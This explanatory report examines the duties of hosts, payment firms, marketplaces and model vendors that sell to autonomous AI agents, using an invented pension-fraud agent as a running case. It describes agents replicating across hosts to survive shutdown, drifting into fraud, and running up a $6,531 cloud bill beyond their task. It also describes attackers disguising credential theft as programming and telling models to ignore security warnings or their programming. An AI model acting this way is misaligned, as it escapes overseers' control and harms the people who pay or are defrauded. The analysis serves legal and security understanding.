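# What hosts, marketplaces, payment firms and API vendors owe the public when their paying customers are autonomous agents

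## How software agents buy services, and the case followed throughout

An autonomous agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, including purchases, without a person approving each one. It usually consists of a large language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a code editor and a payment wallet. Agents can now buy most of what they run on, such as servers, domain names and access to other AI models, and they can hire people for physical tasks. Much of this trade is routine. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a developer puts an allowance into the agent's wallet and the agent spends it on live web data, computing power or code security checks as the work requires.

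Sellers have always had a few customers who mean harm. Contract law, financial regulation and tort law give sellers reasons, and sometimes duties, to refuse or report them. These rules developed around people and companies, which have names, addresses and something to lose. A software agent may have these only through somebody else, or not at all. The question is what its suppliers then owe the public, especially people the agent might hurt who never dealt with those suppliers.

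### Buyers and sellers

An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for. An agent customer is any autonomous agent that orders and pays for a service, whoever holds the account, and its providers are the businesses that sell to it. There are four kinds of provider. Hosts rent out servers and storage, and this category includes registrars, which sell domain names, because a website needs both. Marketplaces connect buyers with outside sellers, some of whom sell their own labour. Payment firms issue or move the money. API vendors sell the use of their software one request at a time, through an application programming interface, and agents often buy AI model output from them. A large company can be several of these at once.

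An agent usually spends its principal's money. Cloudflare (2026), which runs a large network for hosting and protecting websites, announced in April that agents could open accounts, buy domains and deploy software there on behalf of their users. Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates a record of such purchases. As Valentin explains in *The Agent Economy*, the user signs a digital "mandate" stating the goal and the spending cap, and further mandates record the basket and the charge.

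Even here, responsibility can be hard to assign. If an agent buys the wrong thing, or a malicious instruction diverts its spending, Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* lists four parties who might be responsible: the user, the merchant, the model's developer and the operator of the agent's platform. It warns that there may be no clear precedent for choosing among them. Still, each of these is a person or company that a provider or a court has some chance of finding.

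A self-funded agent pays its running costs from money it controls. The money is normally in a self-custodied wallet, which is a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by whoever holds its key, with no account at a firm. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that cryptocurrency users can create accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification, and that the transfers are irreversible. An agent is ownerless if nobody can find its principal, or if the principal no longer controls it. A self-funded agent is not necessarily ownerless, because a developer may still take a share of its earnings. Conversely, an agent on an allowance becomes ownerless if its owner dies or loses the key while the wallet still holds money.

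### Paying without an account

The most widely used payment method designed for agents is x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request with a stablecoin, without an account. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The protocol is named after status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's engineers reserved in the 1990s but then hardly anyone used. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025. In July 2026 it handed the protocol to a new x402 Foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe, Google and Amazon Web Services, according to the Linux Foundation (2026).

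Suppose an agent wants to look up a company record that costs two cents. Cloudflare's *x402*, a guide for developers, gives the sequence:

1. The agent requests the record from the seller's server, much as a browser requests a page.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a block of payment details: the price, the token it accepts, the blockchain network and the seller's wallet address.
3. The agent's software signs an authorisation to transfer two cents, typically in the dollar stablecoin USDC, and repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
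4. The server verifies the payment and settles it on the blockchain. Most sellers delegate both jobs to a facilitator, an intermediary that checks the signature and broadcasts the transfer but never holds the money.
5. The server returns the record, with a confirmation of settlement.

The seller never needs to ask who is paying. It receives a wallet address, a valid signature and the contents of the request. Cards cannot serve this market because their fixed fees far exceed the price. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu et al., 2026) cites Stripe's standard US online rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, which would be about fifteen times the price of the two-cent record. The exchange is also fast, and buyers are spending from new wallets sooner. Grigera Naón reports an analysis by the blockchain firm Chainalysis of how long new wallets hold money before spending it. The median was 73 days in late 2025,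 but only 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A provider would have little time to look into a new customer before serving it.

It is hard to tell from headline transaction counts how much agents buy this way. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 settlements between May 2025 and September 2026. Hodge then removed addresses paying themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers, which left $25.62 million, about half the total. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that remainder, or $154,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. The range is wide because a scheduled script and an agent leave the same record on the blockchain. Hodge looked for payers whose amounts vary, so the tests would miss an agent that repeatedly buys one thing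 at one price.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view using a different method in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* They traced 136.7 million settlements on Base, the blockchain that Coinbase incubated, over 280 days to June 2026. In 21% of them, the money went round a closed loop or back to the same wallet. In a further 64%, the payer and recipient belonged to one linked cluster of wallets. Those payments aren't necessarily fake, since a company that keeps wallets for its customers produces the same pattern, but they aren't evidence of independent demand. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million settlements on Base in the 30 days before 3 August 2026, without removing self-dealing. These totalled about $639,000, an average of 5.5 cents each, and came from 16,892 buyers.

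The trade therefore involves little money, and most of its volume does not come from agents. This matters for deciding how much cost per sale a new duty could justify. It matters less for estimating how much damage one customer can do, because the price of a server or domain name does not predict how a customer will use it.

### Whether an agent can earn its keep

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask in *Self-Sovereign Agent* what an agent would need to keep running without a human sponsor, and describe four levels of independence.

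A level 1 agent uses tools and works through long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and money, and can stop it by withdrawing them. A level 2 agent holds its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs, but it still runs on a particular server or through a particular account, so a host can shut it down however large its balance. A level 3 agent can rent new servers, transfer its keys, memory and instructions to them and continue running there, so it survives as long as it replicates faster than providers remove the copies. A level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies and code, test the changes and deploy them, so it can adapt when a platform bans it or a line of business stops making money.

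For a provider, the important step is from level 2 to level 3. Up to level 2, one host acting alone can shut the agent down permanently, but from level 3 onward it removes only one copy.

The threshold for level 2 is a break-even condition. Over a chosen period, expected revenue must at least equal operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The cost terms cover model calls (inference), outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failures and retries. An agent might spend $6.00 a day on model calls, $1.50 on tools, $0.80 on its server, $0.20 on fees and $1.50 on failed attempts, so that C_op is $10.00. It tries five small writing jobs a day at $4 each, and clients accept and pay for 40% of them, so E[R] is 5 × 0.4 × $4, or $8.00. The agent loses $2 a day, and a starting balance of $60 lasts a month. It would break even if clients accepted half the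 jobs, or if model calls cost $4 a day instead of $6.

Because the condition concerns averages, an agent can meet it and still run out of money. Suppose the same agent switches from writing to fraud and has a one-in-a-hundred chance each day of taking $1,000. Its expected revenue is $10 a day, exactly its costs. But $60 pays for only six days, and the chance of six days without a success is 0.99⁶, about 94%. An agent in a risky trade needs reserves, and early on these can only come from somebody else. So a self-funded agent will often have a person behind it, at least at the start, and a first deposit that an investigator might trace.

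Fraud can also happen without anyone planning it. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent set to maximise revenue over a long period may learn that illicit work earns more than lawful work and drift towards it, even though its developer did not intend this. They think training a model to respect legal and ethical limits can reduce this risk but not remove it.

Writing in April 2026, they found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real freelance projects, on which even leading agents completed 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. They contrast this with one developer's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They quote a running cost of roughly a dollar an hour for one cheap model, or about $168 for a week of continuous operation, so the blogging agent might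 just have covered its costs. However, the earnings figure covers only one week and is self-reported.

The benchmark result dates from 2025, and models have improved so much since then that it is a poor guide to what an agent can do now. Later evidence on demand is also discouraging for agents. Ling and colleagues examined the catalogue in which sellers advertise x402 services to agents. Its 25,163 listings on Base directed payments to only 811 distinct recipients, of whom 624 had ever been paid. The median lifetime revenue of those 624 was $3.96, and just 249 had earned at least $10. An agent with the $10-a-day costs in the example would spend the median seller's lifetime revenue in under ten hours. However, these sellers include businesses run by people, and an agent could look for income elsewhere, in freelance work, trading or crime. The figures show that the market for one kind of work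 is thin, but they don't show how well a capable agent might do in others.

Qu and colleagues add that an agent need not be profitable all the time or at everything; a narrow niche or an occasional good month may be enough. This threshold matters less to the public than to the agent, because an agent that never breaks even can still do harm while someone's seed money lasts.

### Conway Cloud

The payment protocol and the agent wallets already existed when, in February 2026, a project called Conway tried to add a place where agents could use them to buy their own computing. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an article in the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, describes Conway Cloud as a market for Linux servers and model access, payable in stablecoins, with no account, no human registration and no know-your-customer (KYC) check of who the customer is.

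The service came with a template for its intended customer, an autonomous agent. According to the template's documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, the agent generates its own wallet when it first starts, uses it to sign in to the service, and begins work on a "genesis prompt", the opening instructions from its creator. It then buys servers, domain names and the use of leading AI models. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can rent a new server, fund a second wallet, start a "child" there and give it separate instructions. The design aims at level 4 on Qu and colleagues' scale, whether or not it reached that level in practice.

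The documentation also contains a constitution of three laws, which every child inherits. The highest law forbids harming, deceiving or defrauding people, even if obeying it means the agent runs out of money and stops. The laws are a serious attempt to build restraint into the product, but they restrain only agents that run the template unaltered. The code is open source, so anyone can publish a version without the laws, and the documentation offers Conway Cloud's services to "any agent". The laws therefore can't replace checks by the seller. The claim that no human is needed is also somewhat overstated, because a person installs the template, writes the opening instructions, enters a creator's address and can top up the balance.

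Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected within days. According to Bankless, he argued that agents of this kind lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI, which is the wrong direction however elegant the mechanism, and that Ethereum should provide guardrails for AI rather than a place to launch unsupervised agents. Nader Dabit, a software executive, replied that crypto has always advanced through experiment, and that the people who moved it forward often released something strange before anyone understood why it mattered. Bankless partly agreed with both and wanted more such experiments, but in controlled settings.

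Dabit's reply is a fair defence of building the technology but a weaker defence of selling to anyone, because a public market for servers, unlike an experiment in a closed environment, may have many outside victims. Buterin's objection was about where the technology should go, and it does not settle what a seller must do about a particular customer.

It is unclear whether Conway Cloud still takes orders. Bankless had not yet seen proof that it worked at any meaningful scale, and an undated note in the project's documentation says only that its creator had bought more servers. At least one other service uses a similar business model. ClawHub's *x402 Compute*, a listing in a directory of add-ons for agents, sells access to AI models and to servers from the established hosting companies Vultr and DigitalOcean for stablecoins. Under such an arrangement, the host's customer of record may be a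 reseller, and the host may not see the agent using its servers.

### Where an obligation could come from

A provider's duties towards an agent customer could arise from contract. Terms of service usually forbid fraud and other abuse, and allow the provider to suspend or close an account. But they chiefly protect the provider. The right to suspend an account does not oblige the provider to use it, and someone defrauded by a customer is not a party to the agreement and generally cannot enforce it. Purchases through x402 raise a more basic problem, because nobody may ever have agreed to any terms.

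KYC statutes, by contrast, require certain businesses, above all banks, to identify their customers, verify their identities and monitor their transactions. The business owes these duties chiefly to the state, which can penalise a breach even if no one was harmed. The duties apply only to the businesses a statute covers. Allen and colleagues note that in 2013 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, classed firms that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. Stablecoin issuers have their own regulations, while a company that rents out servers may fall outside such laws.

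Providers may also face liability after somebody has lost money or been injured. The obvious defendant is the customer, but if the customer is out of reach, the injured person may sue its suppliers under rules of secondary liability, which make one party legally responsible for a wrong that another committed. Selling a wrongdoer something useful is rarely enough to make a supplier liable. Courts tend to look at what the supplier knew and how much it helped, and they may treat wilful blindness (suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirming it) as knowledge. Online businesses may also have a safe harbour, a rule that shields a provider from liability while it meets set conditions. Unlike a KYC statute, liability rules do not set out in advance exactly what a provider must check, but the prospect of a lawsuit can still change how it behaves.

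### The running case

This report follows an invented case to compare these rules on the same facts. Magpie is a self-funded agent. An anonymous developer started it, put $200 of USDC into its self-custodied wallet and has not intervened since. Magpie's entry in a public registry of agents gives the wallet's address and states, in plain English, that Magpie exists to defraud pensioners. Anyone who searches for the address will find the entry.

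Magpie makes four purchases from this wallet, all through x402. It pays a registrar $12 for a domain name that resembles the name of a pensions helpline. It rents a server from a host for $5 a month and puts up a website on it offering to "release" pension savings early. It buys model calls from an API vendor, at about a cent each, to write emails to elderly people and answer their replies. It also uses a marketplace where agents can hire people (Qu and colleagues mention a real one, RentaHuman) to pay someone $40 to collect an envelope from a parcel shop and post it to another address. The worker does not know that the envelope holds a pensioner's bank card. A facilitator relays each payment, and a stablecoin issuer backs the tokens.

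Within two months, pensioners in the United States, France and Britain have lost money, including a retired bus driver in Ohio who lost $9,000. The case leaves open whether the developer still holds a copy of the wallet's key and whether anyone at the companies that served Magpie ever read its profile, because the answer may depend on these facts.

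## Who the law treats as the customer

Magpie paid for a domain name, a server, model calls and an errand, but it was not legally the buyer. Only a legal person can make a contract, owe money or defend a lawsuit. A legal person is a human being, or an organisation such as a company that the law allows to own property and sue in its own name. Qu and colleagues note that legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent actor, and usually hold its developers, deployers or operators responsible for what it does. A provider therefore has to look for its customer among the people and organisations behind the agent.

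The word "agent" causes some confusion here because in law it already means a person who agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that software cannot agree to anything in this sense, and that courts cannot discipline it with the financial and criminal penalties that restrain human agents. They still think agency law is a useful guide to what a user has authorised.

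### Contracts made by software

In the United States, the starting point is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute for the states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. An "electronic agent" is a program that starts or answers a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did. According to the act's official comments, the intention that a contract requires comes from the people who program and use the machine.

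Section 14 makes an agent's purchases binding, but it presupposes that each agent belongs to a party. The Act defines a transaction as occurring between persons, which include individuals, companies, trusts, estates, public bodies and other legal or commercial entities. It defines programs separately. Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. According to the comments, this includes the acts of the person's software, such as a computer that sends a purchase order when stock runs low. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day learn and rewrite their own instructions, and expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened, but they did not suggest that a program could become a party.

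The comments also discuss anonymous buyers. If a visitor enters a website without giving a name or agreeing to any conditions, there may be no legal relationship. If she has to click "I agree" after a chance to see the conditions, they bind her. A purchase through x402 falls between these examples. The buyer's software has accepted a price and paid it, which looks like a sale, but unless the server also presented its terms, the seller would struggle to show that the buyer had agreed to a ban on fraud. The signed payment is good evidence that whoever held the wallet's key authorised it, but it does not show who that was. The drafters expected proof to be the main difficulty with anonymous customers.

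UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, addressed the problem again in 2024 with its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation. Article 7 first applies any procedure the parties have agreed on for attributing a system's actions. If there is none, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. Businesses that trade regularly through software can agree on a procedure, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting terms for them in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the European Law Institute has yet to approve.

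Under UNCITRAL's guide for legislators, the person behind an agent's action is the one with the strongest link to it. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, the type of contract and what is customary in the trade. That person need not know about the individual purchase. Article 7 of the model law only identifies the person behind an action, while other law determines whether that person must pay or can escape the contract because of a mistake. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but these factors are a practical way to think about agents whose ownership is unclear.

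### The $6,531 Amazon bill

An incident in May 2026 shows how attribution works when a person owns the account. It began when an agent asked to join DN42, a hobbyist network where people practise running the technology behind the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the message, in which the agent called itself "a friendly AI agent", named its user as JertLinc and said the user wanted an index of the network. The agent had until the following week, when the key its user had given it for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, would expire.

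InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent, which had full access to the Amazon account, specified five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services. It then reapplied its set-up template repeatedly, duplicating the whole arrangement. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531.30. People following the incident estimated that the job could have run on a $5-a-month server. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

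Only fragments of the operator's side are available. The account JertLinc3522 sent a message arguing that the agent, not a human, had made the mistake, and that this was grounds for a refund. According to the chat logs, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

Blaming the agent would probably fail as a legal argument. The operator supplied the key, set the task and the deadline, and wanted the result. Under section 9 the orders were the operator's acts, carried out with the operator's software, even though nobody approved the five servers. UNCITRAL's factors support the same conclusion. The discount doesn't undermine it, because it came from a negotiation rather than a ruling, and a company can forgive part of a debt without conceding that the customer never owed it. To Amazon, the operator was an ordinary customer with a card who could complain, negotiate and pay.

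However, a valid key does not always identify the right person. InfoQ also reports that attackers stole the access keys of a three-person agency, whose Amazon bill was usually $10 to $15 a month, and ran up $14,000 in AI model charges in a day. The agency owned the account, but it had neither made the requests nor deployed the software that made them. Under the comments on section 9, a person in this position can rebut attribution by proving fraud or forgery, although the account's terms may still make the customer pay for what a thief does with its keys.

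### When an agent exceeds its instructions

The Amazon operator might have had a better argument about authority. In Riedl and Desai's example, a principal asks a human agent to send a document by overnight mail for no more than $100. The agent can choose a $95 courier over a $75 one if it seems more likely to meet the deadline, because an agent's authority includes what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. An agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. A software agent has no money of its own, so the loss must fall on the user, the seller or whoever supplied the agent.

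UNCITRAL's model law includes an optional rule for such cases. Under Article 8, a seller cannot rely on an automated action if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it. The Amazon operator would have had trouble showing the first condition, because the operator had given the agent unrestricted access, and the second, because a cloud company sells large servers every day. The repeated duplicate orders would have been the operator's best evidence. Riedl and Desai mention a real shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. That seller would have had even less reason to suspect a mistake.

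Article 8 protects the person behind the agent from an unwanted bill, but it doesn't protect outsiders. If an agent exceeds its instructions by defrauding a stranger, the server's seller may still be entitled to its $5, and the stranger needs a different kind of claim.

### Responsibility for harm

That claim will usually be in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and fraud. The victim has to show that a particular person is responsible for the loss. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss a product liability suit against the developers of an AI chatbot over a teenager's suicide. The judge did not treat the chatbot itself as a legal actor.

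The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it took effect on 1 January 2026. Defendants may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support for the bill from the state's labour federation and opposition from the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce.

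AB 316 removes a defense but creates no new ground for suing, so a victim must still prove negligence, fraud or some other wrong. Suppose a developer releases an agent to sell cleaning products, and after a year of adjusting its own methods, the agent starts taking payment for goods that do not exist. The developer cannot argue that the agent turned to fraud by itself, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen the change or that a later user altered the agent's instructions. These two arguments may rest on much the same evidence as the barred one, and a court would have to separate them.

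AB 316 also does not clearly cover every provider. An API vendor that trained the model behind a fraudulent email "developed" an AI, so it loses the autonomy defence if a victim alleges that the model caused the loss. A registrar that sold the agent a domain name has not obviously developed, modified or used the model. It would more naturally argue that it sold an ordinary service and owed the victim no duty, a defence that AB 316 does not affect.

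### When the principal has vanished

So far there has been somebody to sue or bill. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, imagines agents that outlast their principals, some of which are online collectives whose members drift away. The blockchain does not record that a principal has disappeared, and the wallet keeps paying. Some agents also run inside secure hardware that generates and seals their keys, so even the person who deployed them cannot sign for them. An agent stops if its money runs out, but anyone can restart it by sending more.

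If an agent's owner is unknown, the law can still attribute its purchases to whoever started it, even if the provider never learns that person's name. The problems are evidence and enforcement. If the owner no longer exists, there may be no suitable person to hold responsible. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act counts an estate as a person, so a dead developer's estate is a possible candidate, but its executor may not know that the agent exists and may have no way to stop it. A stranger who sends the agent $20 has kept it running, but would be a weak candidate under UNCITRAL's factors because they neither chose its purchases nor gained from them.

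Hu and Fangting call such agents "feral" and compare them with animals. Owners are responsible for harm done by their domesticated animals, but nobody is responsible for harm done by a feral one. The law may also punish abandonment, to discourage owners from letting domesticated animals become feral. The comparison fits an agent that becomes ownerless by accident better than one that somebody built to commit fraud and then deliberately released. In the second case, the wrong began before the release, so responsibility for it should not end when the owner gives up control.

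Many of the statutes that might govern a provider are also written as if whoever uses its service were a person. US identification rules for banks broadly define a "customer" as a person who opens an account, and an ownerless agent with a self-custodied wallet is not a person and has not opened one. The European Union's Digital Services Act defines a "recipient" of an online service as a natural or legal person who uses it. Section 230, the main US safe harbour for online content, depends on whether another "person or entity" was responsible for the content. It is even unclear who the model law's "person who uses the system" is once the last user has died. A court could often treat whoever launched the agent as the relevant person, but that reading becomes more strained as the agent's behaviour moves further from what that person set up.

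A provider can still have duties when its customer is an agent with no owner. For example, a rule that forbids companies to help with a fraud may apply no matter who commits it. The lack of an owner affects duties that depend on there being a customer, such as checking the customer's identity or sending them a notice, because the provider has nobody to check or notify.

### Copies on several hosts

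An agent that copies itself is hard to count. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who asks an AI to improve a slow internet connection. The AI starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' systems, and together they break into a defence contractor's network. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can say which of them approved the intrusion.

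"Thin" identification ties each AI action to a human principal, while "thick" identification also distinguishes one AI from another, so that a penalty reaches the one that misbehaved. If one developer runs copies of an agent on five hosts, thin identification is enough for most purposes, because the purchases can all be traced to the same person, however many wallets paid for them. If the principal has vanished, each host can deal only with its own copy, and it is unclear whether the five copies are one customer or five.

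Qu and colleagues describe three ways a developer might arrange the money of an agent's copies. All the copies can share one wallet, each can keep its own, or each can keep its own and pass part of any surplus to a wallet shared with the developer. A shared wallet links the copies, and surplus flowing to the developer is evidence of benefit, one of UNCITRAL's factors. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements with a shared wallet to appear before fully independent wallets, because they pay the developer. With independent wallets, a victim who seized one copy's money would have no claim on the rest unless a court accepted that the copies were a single agent.

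### The argument for limited legal personality

One response would be to make the agent itself a legal person for limited purposes. Qu and colleagues present the case for this as practical and do not suggest that software deserves human rights. Compensation orders, injunctions and audits need a stable target that can hold assets and bear duties, as companies already do without being human. An agent with limited legal personhood could be sued or fined, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond before it traded.

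Arbel and colleagues add that penalties for humans will not deter every harm, because agents increasingly make decisions that no human sees. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal. If breaking the law means losing them, a competent agent has a reason to comply, whether or not it is conscious or cares about the law. Deterrence requires thick identification, because a fine does not deter an agent if a different agent pays it. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a registered company run by AIs, with identifiable human owners. The company would hold the money and computing power, so the AIs in charge would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect such companies to become stable entities that can be fined.

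The main objection to giving an agent legal personality is that it would shield the people behind the agent. Suppose the retired bus driver in Ohio could sue only Magpie for the lost $9,000. Magpie's developer put in $200, and the first domain, server and errand cost $57. Magpie would have less than $143 of that money left, plus any stolen funds still in its wallet. A developer could move the proceeds out, abandon the agent and start another for $200. Qu and colleagues recognise this danger. They prefer to make the agent's assets available to victims, by freezing or seizing its funds, while keeping people liable if they materially enable its deployment or benefit from it, especially if they omitted required safeguards.

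This compromise is more persuasive than legal personhood alone, and much of it may not require personhood. US courts already hear forfeiture cases against property without treating the property as a person. They do need a practical way to reach the property, such as a stablecoin issuer that can freeze tokens, because an order addressed to a self-custodied wallet achieves nothing if nobody will hand over the key. Hu and Fangting are also sceptical of personhood, which they think would give legal approval to the agent's separation from human control and do nothing to prevent it.

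### Who bought Magpie's server

Under these rules, the best candidate for Magpie's customer of record is the anonymous developer, who deployed Magpie and supplied the $200. If the developer also wrote the registry entry about defrauding pensioners, every purchase served the purpose the developer set Magpie up for. It would not matter that the developer never saw the order for the server. Where California law applied, AB 316 would also prevent the developer from blaming Magpie's autonomy for the pensioners' losses.

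The strength of this attribution depends on whether the developer still has a copy of the wallet key, which is unknown. If they do, they can spend the stolen money and cut off Magpie's funds by emptying the wallet, so they have both control and benefit. If they destroyed the only other copy on the first day, they have neither, and only the deployment connects them to later purchases. That is probably still enough, since nobody else has a stronger link. The marketplace may be able to name the worker who forwarded the envelope, but the worker did not know about the fraud and was only carrying out Magpie's order.

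None of this identifies the developer to the four providers. The host can say in principle that it sold a server to the developer, but it cannot send the developer a bill or a warning. If the bus driver's lawyer obtained the host's records, they might contain little more than a wallet address, the payment times and whatever Magpie had stored on the server.

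## What a provider can know about an agent's aims

The host's records would not lead the bus driver's lawyer to Magpie's developer, but they might show what Magpie was doing. A missing principal causes trouble well before any lawsuit, because a seller needs to know whom an agent acts for to decide whether to do business with that person. Riedl and Desai call this the disclosure problem. If nobody comes forward, the provider has to judge the agent instead. The agent may have a stated aim, a goal that it or its principal has declared in text the provider can read. Otherwise the provider must look for an inferable aim, one it could reasonably work out from orders, payments or behaviour.

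### What each provider sees

Each kind of provider sees a different part of an agent's activity.

| Provider | What it usually sees | What it usually misses | What it sees of Magpie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host (servers) | Traffic volumes, public web pages, complaints from outsiders | The contents of encrypted traffic, the customer's plans | A $5 server with a website offering early "release" of pensions |
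| Host (registrar) | The domain name, complaints about it | What the customer will put there | A name resembling that of a pensions helpline |
| Payment firm | Amounts, times, the wallets of payer and payee | The goods and their purpose | Payments of $12, $5 and $40, and many of about a cent |
| Marketplace | Task descriptions, messages to workers, workers' complaints | What happens after the task | A $40 errand to collect an envelope and post it on |
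| API vendor (AI models) | Prompts and outputs | What the agent does with the outputs | Emails to elderly people and answers to their replies |

The model vendor usually has the best view of an agent's aim. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the agent's software normally resends the agent's instructions each time, along with the recent history of the task. If Magpie's instructions mention defrauding pensioners, the vendor may receive them with every request. But Magpie could leave out the fraud and ask only for a friendly reply to a retired teacher worried about her pension, a request that a real helpline might also make. An agent that runs an openly available model on a rented server has no model vendor.

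Payment firms can see little of an agent's purpose, although how much they see depends partly on the protocol. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, notes that the Agent Payments Protocol includes "payment intents", machine-readable descriptions of the outcome the buyer wants. From an intent, a payment firm would learn that Magpie wanted a server for up to $5 a month, but not what the server was for, unless Magpie chose to include that.

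The lookalike name, the website and the errand could each be innocent, but they are more suspicious together. No provider has all three in its own records. The blockchain publicly links the payments to one wallet but does not show the orders. Magpie's aim appears in full only in the registry entry.

### Agents with stated harmful aims

The best-known early example is ChaosGPT. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, somebody in 2023 used Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let a language model plan and act by itself, to create an agent whose goals included destroying humanity and attaining immortality. It researched nuclear weapons, tried to recruit other agents and posted two tweets to an account with 19 followers. Futurism reports that one agent it approached replied that it stood for peace. ChaosGPT told this agent to ignore its programming but still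 failed to recruit it.

ChaosGPT did no known harm. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* attributed this to a lack of intelligence and means, and warned that once an AI can cause severe harm, only one person needs to ask for it. ChaosGPT also shows that an agent's stated aim can reach one supplier but not another. Auto-GPT relied on OpenAI's models, so the goals passed through OpenAI's systems in plain English. The search engine received questions about a Soviet bomb, which a history student might also have asked.

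In January 2026, an agent called "Evil" made a more public declaration on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. In a manifesto titled "Total Purge", it promised to end "the age of humans", according to The Express Tribune's *Moltbook*. It was unclear how many people were behind the site's accounts. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that some humans appeared to be posing as agents. According to Complex, the site had leaked the tokens that agents used to sign in, which made it easy for outsiders to post under an agent's name. A man named Peter Girnus said he had written another viral Moltbook manifesto himself, in 20 minutes.

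Even if a language model wrote "Evil"'s manifesto unaided, that would be weak evidence of a plan. Tech Brew (2026) argued that any site like Moltbook would probably produce a destroy-all-humans manifesto, because the models have learned from so much apocalyptic science fiction. It also noticed an unusual number of posts with identical wording, which looked more like spam or human prompting. A provider could not have relied on news and social media to judge the manifesto. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a science website's headline that presented the purge as a threat to humanity. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* found that many of the most popular posts on X about Moltbook were fake.

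An agent discovered in the summer of 2026 had a more practical aim and did not advertise it. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI model on the internet. Attackers mistook it for a real model and sent it their agent's complete instructions, which included about 74 tools for tasks such as finding vulnerable computers, stealing databases and controlling networks of infected machines. *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the same agent, adds that in a mode named Skynet, it could take up to 100,000 steps without an operator. It would look for new targets, infect them and install cryptocurrency-mining software.

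The attackers had to describe the work to the model because the model was going to plan it, but they tried to make the work look innocent. According to Antipov, they presented reading passwords and access keys as ordinary programming and told the model to ignore security warnings. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used a similar disguise earlier that year, telling Anthropic's Claude model that the work was defensive security testing.

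The Skynet operators also avoided becoming anybody's customer. Their agent looked for exposed models and stolen access keys, so the victims paid and, as Poireault notes, the operators avoided account bans. Symantec learned the agent's aim because its staff were studying everything the decoy received. A small company that had exposed a model by mistake might have logged the same text and never read it.

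### Why declarations and silence can both mislead

A declaration of harmful intent may be a joke. ChaosGPT's creator published a video of the experiment, which someone seriously planning a massacre would be unlikely to do. It may also be a test, since security teams attack systems with the owners' permission and researchers sometimes pose as dangerous customers to see how sellers react. The Skynet agent shows that this can be hard to judge even from complete records. Antipov reports that the captured history contained three earlier runs, all against a legal training platform, and that the agent found nothing to exploit there. There was no confirmed break-in elsewhere. Someone who saw those runs without the rest of the instructions might have taken them for a student practising.

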